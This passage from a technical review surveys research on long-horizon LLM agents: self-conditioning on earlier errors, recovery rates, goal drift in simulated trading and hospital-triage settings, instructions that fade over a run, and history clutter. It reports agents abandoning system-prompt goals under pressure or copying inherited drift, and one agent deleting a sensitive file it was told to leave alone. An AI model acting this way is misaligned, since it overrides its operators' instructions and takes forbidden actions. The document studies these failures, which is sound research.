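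Both studies tested Qwen3 models with thinking enabled and removed the thinking that had led to the earlier answers, so neither of these can explain why the results differ. But the tasks were very different. In the running-sum task, the dictionary and all the words so far are still in the context, so a model can work out the total without trusting any earlier answer. Sinha and colleagues read the models' thinking and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues' models could not ignore the faulty draft in this way, because the instructions made them read it closely. A wrong draft also contains a whole line of argument about the problem that the model still has to solve, while a wrong total is only a number. Finally, the competition problems were near the limit of what many of the models could do, whereas adding one number is easy.

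A plausible explanation for both results is that reasoning protects a model more when it can do the next step independently of its past mistakes than when it is still working on the problem it got wrong. An agent filling in 100 unrelated forms would then be fairly safe, while one on its fifth attempt to fix the same bug would not. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, self-conditioning in the running-sum task makes new errors more likely, while contextual drag mainly makes it harder for an agent to correct an error it has already made.

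*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that earlier wrong answers can harm retries. The researchers asked models a question again after a conversation that already contained a wrong answer, without hinting that it was wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost up to 38% of their performance on spatial problems and 40% on coding. Gemini could think before answering, but only for about 2,000 tokens. Models also tended to repeat a correct sample solution when other solutions were available, which suggests that they follow whatever is in the context, right or wrong.

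Training can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the conversations used in reinforcement learning, and small models trained this way did 43% to 60% better in faulty contexts than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. This raised its score on the competition problems in the table from 17.5% to 40.6% when it was given one wrong draft, still below the 51.9% it scored with no draft. However, the trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

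Thinking may protect agents less in long runs than in short tests. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reason more briefly and check their work less often when the context contains a lot of other material. Prompting the models to check everything again reduced the loss of accuracy. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that Qwen3 models did about 2% to 5% better on a multi-turn test of tool use when they could see their earlier thinking. A harness that deletes earlier thinking to give the model a fresh start may therefore also delete something the model needs for its next step.

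### Why the first error is unaffected

Self-conditioning can raise the error rate only after the first error, because until then the run contains no mistakes for the model to condition on. In the formula from the first section, it increases $c_t$, the chance of an error in a run that already contains one, but doesn't change $h_t$, the hazard of the first error.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step of a clean run and a 5% chance at each step after its first mistake. If it never recovers, the average error rate at step $t$ is

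$$e_t = 0.05 - 0.04 \times 0.99^{\,t-1}.$$

This starts at 1% and approaches 5% as fewer and fewer runs remain clean. Now suppose that an agent in the error-prone state has a 10% chance per step of recovering, after which it is as reliable as before. The share of runs in the error-prone state at step $t$ is then

$$x_t = \frac{0.01}{0.11}\left(1 - 0.89^{\,t-1}\right),$$

and the average error rate is $0.01 + 0.04\,x_t$. The share levels off at about 9%, because by then as many runs recover at each step as go wrong.

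| | No self-conditioning | Self-conditioning, no recovery | Self-conditioning, 10% recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at step 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Error rate at step 10 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Error rate at step 50 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Error rate at step 100 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Average number of errors in 100 steps | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Runs with no error in 100 steps | 37% | 37% | 37% |

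Without recovery, errors are 3.5 times as common at step 100 as at step 1, but the share of runs with no errors is exactly the same as it would be without self-conditioning. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't change the success rate on tasks that a single error ruins. It matters on tasks where an agent could still succeed after one error but not after several.

The effect also depends on how long a mistake keeps influencing the model. In their swap puzzles, Guo and colleagues measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. If only the latest step mattered, a single correct step would bring the rate back down, and the average would rise only from 3.1% to about 3.3%. But the text of a mistake normally stays in the context for much more than one step, so its influence may last longer too.

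*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) outlines a case where it never fades and every new error adds to it. If each past error raises the chance of another by a fixed amount $k$, the average error rate is roughly

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+k)^{t-1},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the error rate in a clean run. With a clean rate of 1% and $k = 0.02$, the average is 2.6% at step 50, the same as in the two-state model without recovery. By step 100 it is 7.1%, twice as high as in that model, and it is still climbing. The formula is only an approximation, and nobody has fitted it to data. Distinguishing the two patterns would take runs long enough to show whether the error rate levels off. The hazard of the first error is constant in both.

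Self-conditioning could still make a measured hazard rise in two ways. First, researchers may miss some mistakes. If an agent misreads a file at step 10 and nobody marks it as an error, the model may be conditioning on that mistake when it makes its first recorded error at step 30. Second, researchers may count failed runs instead of errors. If it takes several errors to make a run fail, the risk of failure can grow with each one.

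Wang and colleagues added recovery to their model of collapse from the first section, and it had a large effect. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without collapsing. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of runs do.

### How often agents recover

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often and how quickly agents recovered from their errors in 1,259 runs on websites and desktop applications. Language models identified 1,403 errors and judged whether the agent had resolved each one without outside help, and three researchers checked every judgement. Agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors in a set of browser and desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in a separate set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the first set and three in the second, and the slowest took 78. In one web task,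 an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the problem a step later and reopened the airline's site.

These figures don't fit a constant 10% chance of recovery per step, which would give a median recovery time of about seven steps and let almost every agent recover eventually. Agents fixed many errors almost at once and never fixed many others before the run ended. Suppose the two-state model keeps the same error rates of 1% and 5%, but agents immediately fix 54.8% of errors and never fix the rest. The average error rate then rises to about 1.8% at step 50 and 2.4% at step 100, because the lasting errors accumulate. A high overall recovery rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the error rate will level off early.

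Even this may be too optimistic, because Duan and colleagues counted an error as recovered once the agent had removed the obstacle, though the record of the mistake could still be in its context. In the running-sum task, wrong answers in the history made later errors more likely just by being there. The two-state model assumes that an agent becomes fully reliable again once it has corrected a mistake, but the recovery figures don't show this.

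Better models recover more often. On tasks where all three of the tested models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. Reasoning also seems to help on some tasks but not others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on some tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, but less often on a logic test called LogiQA2. Models also often reach the right answer despite a planted error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error into a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. It corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45%, and gave a wrong answer in the remaining 28%.

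Whether an agent recovers from its errors is closely linked to whether it finishes the task. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Partial recovery may have been no better than none because a run must have at least two errors to recover from only some of them, while many of the other runs may have had just one. Hard tasks also make both recovery and completion less likely, so the gap between 60.0% and 20.6% overstates the effect of recovery itself. Some errors do little damage even without recovery. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that research questions online.

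Rahman and colleagues used a stricter definition of recovery, counting a run as recovered only if the agent went on to solve the task. By that measure, agents recovered from a first mistake in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. Coding agents often failed to spot their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because failed tests and error messages revealed them. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. A language model also classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one, and the share of consequences grew as the runs went on. The two-state model predicts this growth, but an agent that keeps using a wrong file name would also produce it.

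One finding seems to go against self-conditioning. Agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from a later error 76.0% of the time when it was of the same type and 47.5% of the time when it was of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before, so a past mistake and its solution can be useful examples in the context. But the comparison includes only runs in which the agent had already fixed an earlier error, and another error of the same type is probably one that this agent finds easy to fix. It also measures only recovery from errors, so it doesn't show whether the earlier mistake made the later one more likely.

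## The view that goals and instructions lose their hold

An agent can carry out every step competently and still fail because it has stopped working towards what the user asked for. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long runs, treats this goal drift as a separate problem from loss of accuracy. On this view, instructions from the start of a run guide the agent less as the run goes on, so the risk of error could rise even if the steps stayed easy.

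Drift can come about in at least three ways:

- The model forgets an instruction. The text is still in the context, but the model acts as if it were not, perhaps because attention to early text fades.
- The model gives way to pressure. It knows the instruction, but something later in the context, such as an angry e-mail, sways it.
- The model copies. The history contains behaviour that conflicts with the instruction, and the model continues it, which would make drift a form of self-conditioning.

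Forgetting should get worse as the text gets longer, whatever the text contains. Pressure should depend on how many messages arrive and how persuasive they are. Copying depends on what happened earlier in the run, and it can also help, because an agent that has kept to its goal for 50 steps has 50 good examples to follow.

### A simulated hedge fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a portfolio at a fictional firm called Apex Capital. Each step is a quarter in which the agent reads the news and its messages, checks prices and trades stocks. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context, gives it a goal that competes with profit, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so the researchers could use the agent's trades to measure drift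 without relying on what it said about its goals.

The agents came under pressure from articles about more successful rivals, complaints from stakeholders and distracting technical questions. Once an agent had drifted, it also received good news about its new strategy. No message told the agent to change its goal. The most effective messages appealed to the model's training to be helpful, for instance by saying that higher profits would help pension funds.

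With a plain system prompt, the four models tested had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 steps when their goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions (1 is complete drift). Adding to the prompt that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that agents can also drift more readily in one direction than the other on realistic programming tasks, and lists the model's own values, pressure and accumulated context as likely factors.

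Agents had more trouble in another test, where they had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted after it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on track after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy new ones.

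To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions could not explain most of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They call this only suggestive evidence that agents copy their earlier replies, because most of the correlations with the models' original drift were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also can't trade, so it is scored as drifting completely even though it hasn't adopted another goal.

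### Newer models under pressure

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a simpler measure. The drift score at step $t$ is

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the goal in the system prompt, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the competing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. Suppose an agent with $100 million has $80 million in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones. Its score is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.2$, the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Uninvested money counts half, so an agent with $60 million in the right stocks, $10 million in the wrong ones and $30 million in cash scores 0.25. Arike and colleagues added up investments over the whole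 test, whereas this score describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its course can return to zero.

Menon and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking. The system prompt set profit as the goal and explicitly included existing investments. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift. GPT-4o-mini would note which stock had the highest expected growth and then buy a greener one because of the criticism.

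This is good evidence that pressure alone seldom makes newer models drift in runs of this length, but weaker evidence about longer runs. Ten runs of 30 steps give 300 steps per model. Even if no run had drifted, the result would be consistent with a constant drift risk of up to about 1% per step, and at 1% most runs of 100 steps would drift.

### Taking over a drifting run

The same models did much worse when they took over a run in which another model had already drifted. The researchers had each of the other models continue a 30-step GPT-4o-mini run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With thinking, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the goal.

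Qwen3-235B had the same instructions and faced the same kinds of pressure in both tests. It completed 30 steps of its own without drifting, but it drifted when it continued from 30 steps written by GPT-4o-mini. The number of steps was the same, so the difference must come from something in the history. The cause may be the example of GPT-4o-mini's trades, but the inherited history also came with praise for the green strategy and a portfolio that already contained the wrong stocks. In one run, Qwen3-235B cited the fund's growing reputation for sustainability as it continued the drift. Every model also inherited the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the results may depend on that run's peculiarities.

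The goal-reversal test comes closer to isolating copying. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt at the start of the context to make low emissions the goal. The model's own history now contradicted its instructions. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit, although both had stayed on target for 30 steps in the pressure test. With thinking, Claude usually switched. In one run, it noted that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate and chose to sell all its high-emission stocks.

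In the goal-switching test, the agents' system prompt contained instructions to cut emissions until the fund met a target, and then to maximize profit. The fund met the target after 16 or 32 steps, and the agents had to notice this for themselves. The newer models consistently did. Most then had low drift, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude had more trouble. In a harder variant, GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten more steps before another model took over. After a 16-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 and Gemini with thinking consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps, and after a 32-step phase only GPT-5.1 did.

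Menon and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may increase drift, but the longer run also left the models with more old investments to sell. Most of the models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the stocks they already held. Suppose the fund receives $10 million at every step, and GPT-4o-mini has put all of it into the wrong stocks. A model that then invests every new dollar correctly but sells nothing would score 0.72 after the shorter run and 0.81 after the longer one, even though it behaved the same way in both.

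The model families also differed in ways that their tendency to obey the system prompt does not explain. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, the GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, yet switched reliably in the goal-reversal test. An agent can therefore follow the system prompt in a direct conflict and still copy a bad example.

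In a second setting, agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. The system prompt required them to put insured patients first, while deaths, complaints and threats of prosecution pushed them to prioritize by medical need. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes that the queue contained. Most newer models resisted the pressure for 45 steps. After taking over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, all but Qwen3-235B recovered well. In the goal-switching version, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini without thinking did not fully recover.

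Menon and colleagues think the results were better mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue when doctors see them, which clears old mistakes, while the wrong stocks stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them. The score also doesn't measure why an agent drifts. An agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front of the queue may understand its instructions and object to them.

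### Drift that levels off

If each lapse led to more lapses, drift would keep growing until the agent had abandoned its goal. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it usually settles at a stable level instead. They describe it with a recurrence equation, which calculates each turn's drift from the previous turn's:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t.$$

Here $D_t$ is the drift at turn $t$, $g_t(D_t)$ is the model's systematic tendency to drift further or come back, $\eta_t$ is random variation, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder of the goal. The equilibrium is the level at which drift does not change on average. If the average change is a linear function of drift, $a + bD_t$, the equilibrium is $-a/b$.

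Suppose that at each step an agent gains 0.01 of drift and corrects 10% of the drift it already has. Then $a = 0.01$ and $b = -0.1$, and drift levels off at 0.10, where the gain and the correction cancel out. A reminder that removes 0.05 halves the drift, but about half of that improvement is gone seven steps later. To keep drift at 0.05, the harness would have to give a smaller reminder at every step, one that removes 0.005.

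Dongre and colleagues measured drift as the difference between a model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's in the same conversation. In one experiment, Llama and Qwen models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while new requests encouraged a chattier style. In another, the models played customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and had to keep pursuing the customer's goal. The difference from GPT-4.1 fluctuated in both experiments but did not keep growing.

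With reminders at turns 4 and 7, the simulated customers' average difference from GPT-4.1 fell by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of how well they kept to their goals rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The evidence for these equilibria is weaker than the equation suggests. The fitted slope $b$ for the 70B model was −1.05 without reminders. At a slope of exactly −1, the next turn's drift is $a$ plus random variation, whatever the current drift is, so no force pulling the model back is needed to explain the result. For the 8B model with reminders, the slope was −2.44. In a linear model, that would make each departure from the equilibrium 1.44 times as large at the next turn, in the opposite direction, so drift would never settle at 17.6. An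 eight-turn conversation is too short to estimate such a slope reliably. The measured difference between a Llama model and GPT-4.1 may also reflect writing style rather than a lost goal.

The experiments show that drift need not build up over eight or ten turns, even in small models from 2024. They provide little evidence about runs of 100 steps, or about agents whose mistakes persist in something like a portfolio or a set of files.

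### Which instructions fade

An agent can also stop following one instruction while still pursuing its overall goal. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this in single answers. Each prompt contained a formatting instruction, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase, and most also contained an extra task. Three models followed the instruction 86% to 89% of the time without an extra task, but 67% to 72% of the time when they also had to solve five arithmetic problems.

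Compliance fell most for instructions that apply at the end of an answer. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek-V3.1 included a required closing phrase 50 percentage points less often, and the other two models 17 points less often. Compliance with bans on particular words hardly fell. Mittal's explanation is that a ban is relevant to every word the model writes, while a closing phrase matters only once, after hundreds of other tokens. The test used only six prompts for each type of instruction, so the figures are rough.

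Putting the instruction under a heading and adding a reminder at the end raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. This comparison overstates the reminder's effect, because the new prompts also dropped the writing task that had originally come with the instruction. When prompts contained several instructions, the reminder raised compliance by only 2 to 6 percentage points on average, and in some cases lowered it.

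Models obey some bans less often as a conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models read a file of eight formatting rules and then investigate a simulated server fault. After 5 to 25 turns, the models had to write an incident report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but included a required incident number every time. Its compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, while it obeyed three other bans in at least 87% of reports. Qwen 3.5 also obeyed the bullet-point ban less often as the conversation went on, but Gemma 4 broke none of the rules in these tests.

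The model may have kept including the incident number because it copied its earlier answers. Each correct answer adds an example to the history, while obeying a ban leaves nothing to copy and breaking one leaves a bad example. Gamage could not separate this effect from fading attention to the rules. Habit probably matters too, since models tend to use bullet points in reports and can more easily avoid the word "however". The model wrote the same kind of report at every depth, so a harder task can't explain the decline. But Gamage did not exclude runs in which the model had already broken the rule, so the results show that the error rate per step rises, not that a first violation becomes more likely in runs that have had none.

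Forgotten instructions seem to cause few failures in ordinary agent tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, had a language model classify 1,995 failed runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. They define catastrophic forgetting as ignoring a constraint that is still in the context. In one of their examples, an agent filters a shop's results for new items and later puts a refurbished one in the basket. In another, an agent that was told to leave sensitive system files alone deletes one of them. (A harness can also delete an instruction when it summarizes the history, as *Governance Decay* (2026) describes, but then the model has no instruction left to follow.)

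Wang, Bai and colleagues present planning errors and forgetting as the main obstacles in long tasks, but their counts support this only for planning errors, which made up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Forgetting and false assumptions together made up about 2.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.4% for Claude. The true share for forgetting could be somewhat higher if the classifier labelled some failures as planning errors when a forgotten constraint had led to the bad plan.

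### When drift would make the hazard rise

The recurrence equation also shows what could keep drift from levelling off. In the table, drift starts at zero on the trading simulation's scale of 0 to 1, and each step adds 0.01. In the last column, copying also adds 5% of the existing drift at each step.

| Drift after | No correction | Agent corrects 10% of its drift per step | Copying adds 5% of the drift per step |
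|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 30 steps | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 (from step 37) |

Drift levels off if the agent keeps returning to its instructions and can undo what it has done. It accelerates if each lapse makes the next more likely, though it cannot go beyond complete drift. The pattern seems to depend on the model and the task. In the trading simulation, GPT-5.1 recovered from inherited drift, while Qwen3-235B drifted further.

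The hazard of a first error is hard to measure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible. Researchers therefore have to choose how much drift counts as the first error. Wherever they set the threshold, copying should lower the hazard in a clean run, because every step that follows the goal adds a good example for the agent to copy. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents withstand constant pressure in this way, by continuing to respond as they did at the start.

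Forgetting, like context rot, would raise the hazard only while the context kept growing. Pressure from messages would raise it if the pressure accumulated, so that the thirtieth complaint was harder to resist than the first. If only the latest message mattered, the hazard would stay flat.

The hazard is most likely to rise when an instruction first applies late in the run. An agent that must switch goals at step 33 has twice as much contrary behaviour in its history as one that must switch at step 17, and it has no examples of the new behaviour to copy. The same could be true of a coding agent that must update the documentation after finishing everything else. Such an agent may follow its other instructions perfectly until then, so the lapse would be hard to predict from its earlier steps. A reminder just before the instruction applies would make the instruction more recent, but the contrary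 examples would still be in the history.

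## The view that old tool outputs and failed attempts clutter the history

Reminding an agent of its goal leaves the rest of its history in place, and most of that history is tool output. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) report that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step in preliminary tests of the coding agent SWE-agent. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the share at over 85% by the end of a run for agents that research questions online. A single step can add a whole source file, a long folder listing or thousands of tokens of test results.

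On this view, old tool outputs and failed attempts hurt performance more than their length alone would explain. A coding agent's context may hold outdated copies of edited files and three test reports that disagree about which tests fail. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents handle household objects, gave GPT-5.4-mini its full history. In tasks that required tracking changes, the model failed mainly because it misused that history, for instance by relying on an object's old location.

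The history also includes failed attempts that weren't mistakes, such as a sensible search that found nothing. If these make later steps worse, the chance of an error at each step can rise even in a run that has had no errors so far. Self-conditioning can't cause that rise, because it begins only after a first mistake.

### Dead ends compared with neutral text

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether failed work does more harm than other text of the same length. They gave agents questions about fictional people and organizations, with a small collection of documents for each question. For one question, agents had to find which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. Documents about a delegation to the event lead to the answer, but those about its organizing committee do not.

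Before the agent's first step, Xiao and Yu filled its context with ten searches along the dead end. In a control condition, the ten searches were for neutral documents, with the same layout and almost the same length. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own, and they checked whether any of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

Qwen3-Next switched to the productive route every time with no earlier history, in 87% of cases after the neutral history, and in 23.5% after the dead end. In seven of the other eight models, the dead end lowered the switching rate by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the neutral history (15 points for Claude Opus 5), while MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect. The neutral history affected only Qwen3-Next. Describing the earlier work as somebody else's had no detectable effect, so the dead end being the agents' own choice was probably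 not why they stuck to it.

This is good evidence that the content of a history matters apart from its length. But the documents had a median length of only 17 or 18 words, so the harmlessness of ten neutral steps says little about 100,000 tokens of old files. The researchers also told the agent to continue from where it had left off. After ten steps along a dead end, an agent might take that as an instruction to stay on it. (Mittal tested two related conditions, irrelevant text inserted before each step and a compressed history, which a later section covers.)

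Failed attempts at the task itself may do more damage. Gumaan reports that Yang (2026) fitted a model to results on coding tasks and estimated that the error rate is 7.1 times as high when the context still contains a failed attempt. Yang inferred this ratio from overall results, though, so it may partly reflect task difficulty, since agents are more likely to fail at hard tasks.

### Agents that stop too soon

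In real searches, the dead ends are the agent's own. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models, GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. The agents worked on three sets of questions that require many searches: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and xbench-DeepSearch. Each run could last up to 100 steps. A language model then sorted the runs by how they ended, and agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of a sample of 300:

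- The agent gave up and offered no clear answer.
- It gave an answer, but its reasoning showed unresolved doubts.
- It gave an answer that it believed met every condition in the question.
- It gave no answer because it had run out of steps or context.

On BrowseComp, between 45% and 58% of each model's runs ended in what Xia and colleagues call inconclusive search failures, in which the agent gave up or offered a wrong answer that it doubted. None of the BrowseComp runs ended because the agent ran out of steps or context. GLM-4.7 averaged only 28 tool calls per run, and 39% of its runs ended in giving up. Short failed runs tended to end in confident wrong answers, while long failed runs mostly ended inconclusively.

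In one run, an agent was asked who governed a certain state in 2005. The state had the lowest population density in its country, shared its state bird with another state, and had a border of over 800 km with a neighbouring state. The agent settled on Alaska, although Alaska borders no other US state and doesn't share its bird with one. It considered Wyoming and Montana, found neither fitted, suggested the question might contain errors, and named Alaska's governor. The correct answer was the governor of an Indian state.

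Xia and colleagues measured how badly a search was going by having a language model label each step as struggling or not, based on signs such as repeated failed attempts. A run's struggle score is the percentage of its steps labeled as struggling. Among runs of similar length, those with higher scores were generally more likely to end in inconclusive failure. Longer runs were also more likely to end that way than shorter runs with similar scores. When agents stopped inconclusively, the researchers prompted them to continue, up to twice per run. This lowered GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failure on BrowseComp only from 58.2% to 57.8%, or by about two runs in 500.

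### Harder questions also make longer runs

Xia and colleagues infer that agents become more likely to stop as traces of failure build up. But an agent that finds the answer stops searching, so long runs are mostly on hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 20% chance per step of finding the answer, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. The agent also has a 3% chance of giving up at each step, whatever its history contains. It gives up in 21% of the runs that end at step 1 and 56% of those that end at step 20, because almost every run still going by then is on a hard question.

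The researchers grouped questions by difficulty, measured by how often the same model solved them in five runs. Inconclusive endings were common among the failed runs even on questions that the model usually solved, so agents often stopped short on questions within their ability. This doesn't show that they were more likely to stop at step 40 than at step 10 of the same question.

The struggle score doesn't isolate the effect of context length either. A step counts as struggling if the model writes that it still can't find the answer, and a model about to give up writes much the same, so the score overlaps with the measure of giving up. The score is also a percentage, so at 50%, a run of 20 steps contains 10 struggling steps and a run of 60 contains 30. The increase with length at equal scores could therefore come from a longer context or from more dead ends.

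Failure also produces clutter, which makes the correlation between clutter and failure harder to interpret. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that failed runs usually built up larger contexts than successful ones, because failed commands and edits add error messages and faulty patches. There were exceptions, including a version of Gemma that averaged 82,200 tokens in successful runs and 72,300 in failed ones. A better test is to change the history while keeping the question the same, which is roughly what context-management methods do.

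### What happens when the clutter goes

Xia and colleagues compared seven such methods. Three replaced the history with a summary, either after a certain number of tokens or steps or when the agent was struggling. Three others discarded old tool outputs, and one of these also wrote summaries. In the seventh, the main agent gave parts of the work to sub-agents, which worked in their own contexts and returned only summaries. The table shows results for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp.

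| Method | Correct | Gave up or doubtful wrong answer | No answer | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Keep tool outputs from the last 3 steps only | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| Discard all but the last tool output at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
| Summarize at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Use sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

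Across all three question sets, sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9%. For GLM-4.7, summarizing by length worked best, raising its average from 51.8% to 60.4%. The questions were the same with and without these methods, so difficulty can't explain the gains, and something in the full history was making the agents stop early.

However, most of the runs that no longer stopped early still didn't find the answer. Summarizing at 32,000 tokens cut inconclusive failures by 51 percentage points but raised correct answers by only 11.6 points, while runs with no answer rose by 38 points. Similarly, summarizing at 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000 made inconclusive failures far more common (20.2% compared with 2.4%) but barely changed accuracy (45.0% compared with 46.6%).

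These methods also shorten the context, so they can't show whether dead ends or length made the agents stop. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) found in *LOCA-bench* that agents can stop early when they have a lot to read. They gave agents office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from e-mails and a course website, and increased the amount of data from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 14.7%. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most models stopped reading more, although there was more to find. But more data also meant more work, because an agent with more courses has more exams to enter. The largest version also exceeded Claude's context window, so the harness cut off the oldest text.

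### Better decisions or more attempts?

With every method in the table, the agent made roughly two to three times as many tool calls, so the gains could come from searching longer rather than better. Xia and colleagues tested this by giving the plain agent more attempts at each question. They discarded the runs that ended in doubt or giving up and took a majority vote among the rest. With the same number of tool calls, the best context-management method still did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where fewer runs ended inconclusively, repeated attempts did as well or better.

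A majority vote over eight plain runs of Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp scored 52.7%, with about 174 tool calls in total. A single run with sub-agents scored slightly higher with 57 calls. Discarding the doubtful runs before the vote raised the vote's score to 62.3%. Extra attempts clearly help, but on the harder sets a managed history makes better use of them. Each separate attempt began with an empty history, so this comparison is between continuing with a tidied history and starting again, and it doesn't isolate the effect of clutter on a single decision.

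In coding, removing old outputs had much less effect. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested two ways of shortening the history, using five model set-ups on 500 software repair tasks. The first, called masking, replaced tool outputs more than ten steps old with a short placeholder. The second summarized 21 steps at a time and left the latest ten intact. Both cut costs by roughly half in most set-ups, but neither significantly raised the share of tasks solved. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 53.4% with its full history, 54.8% with masking and 53.8% with summaries. If old outputs were a major cause of errors in these runs, removing them should have helped more. The runs were fairly short, though (Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 50 steps with its full history), so a larger effect could still appear in longer ones.

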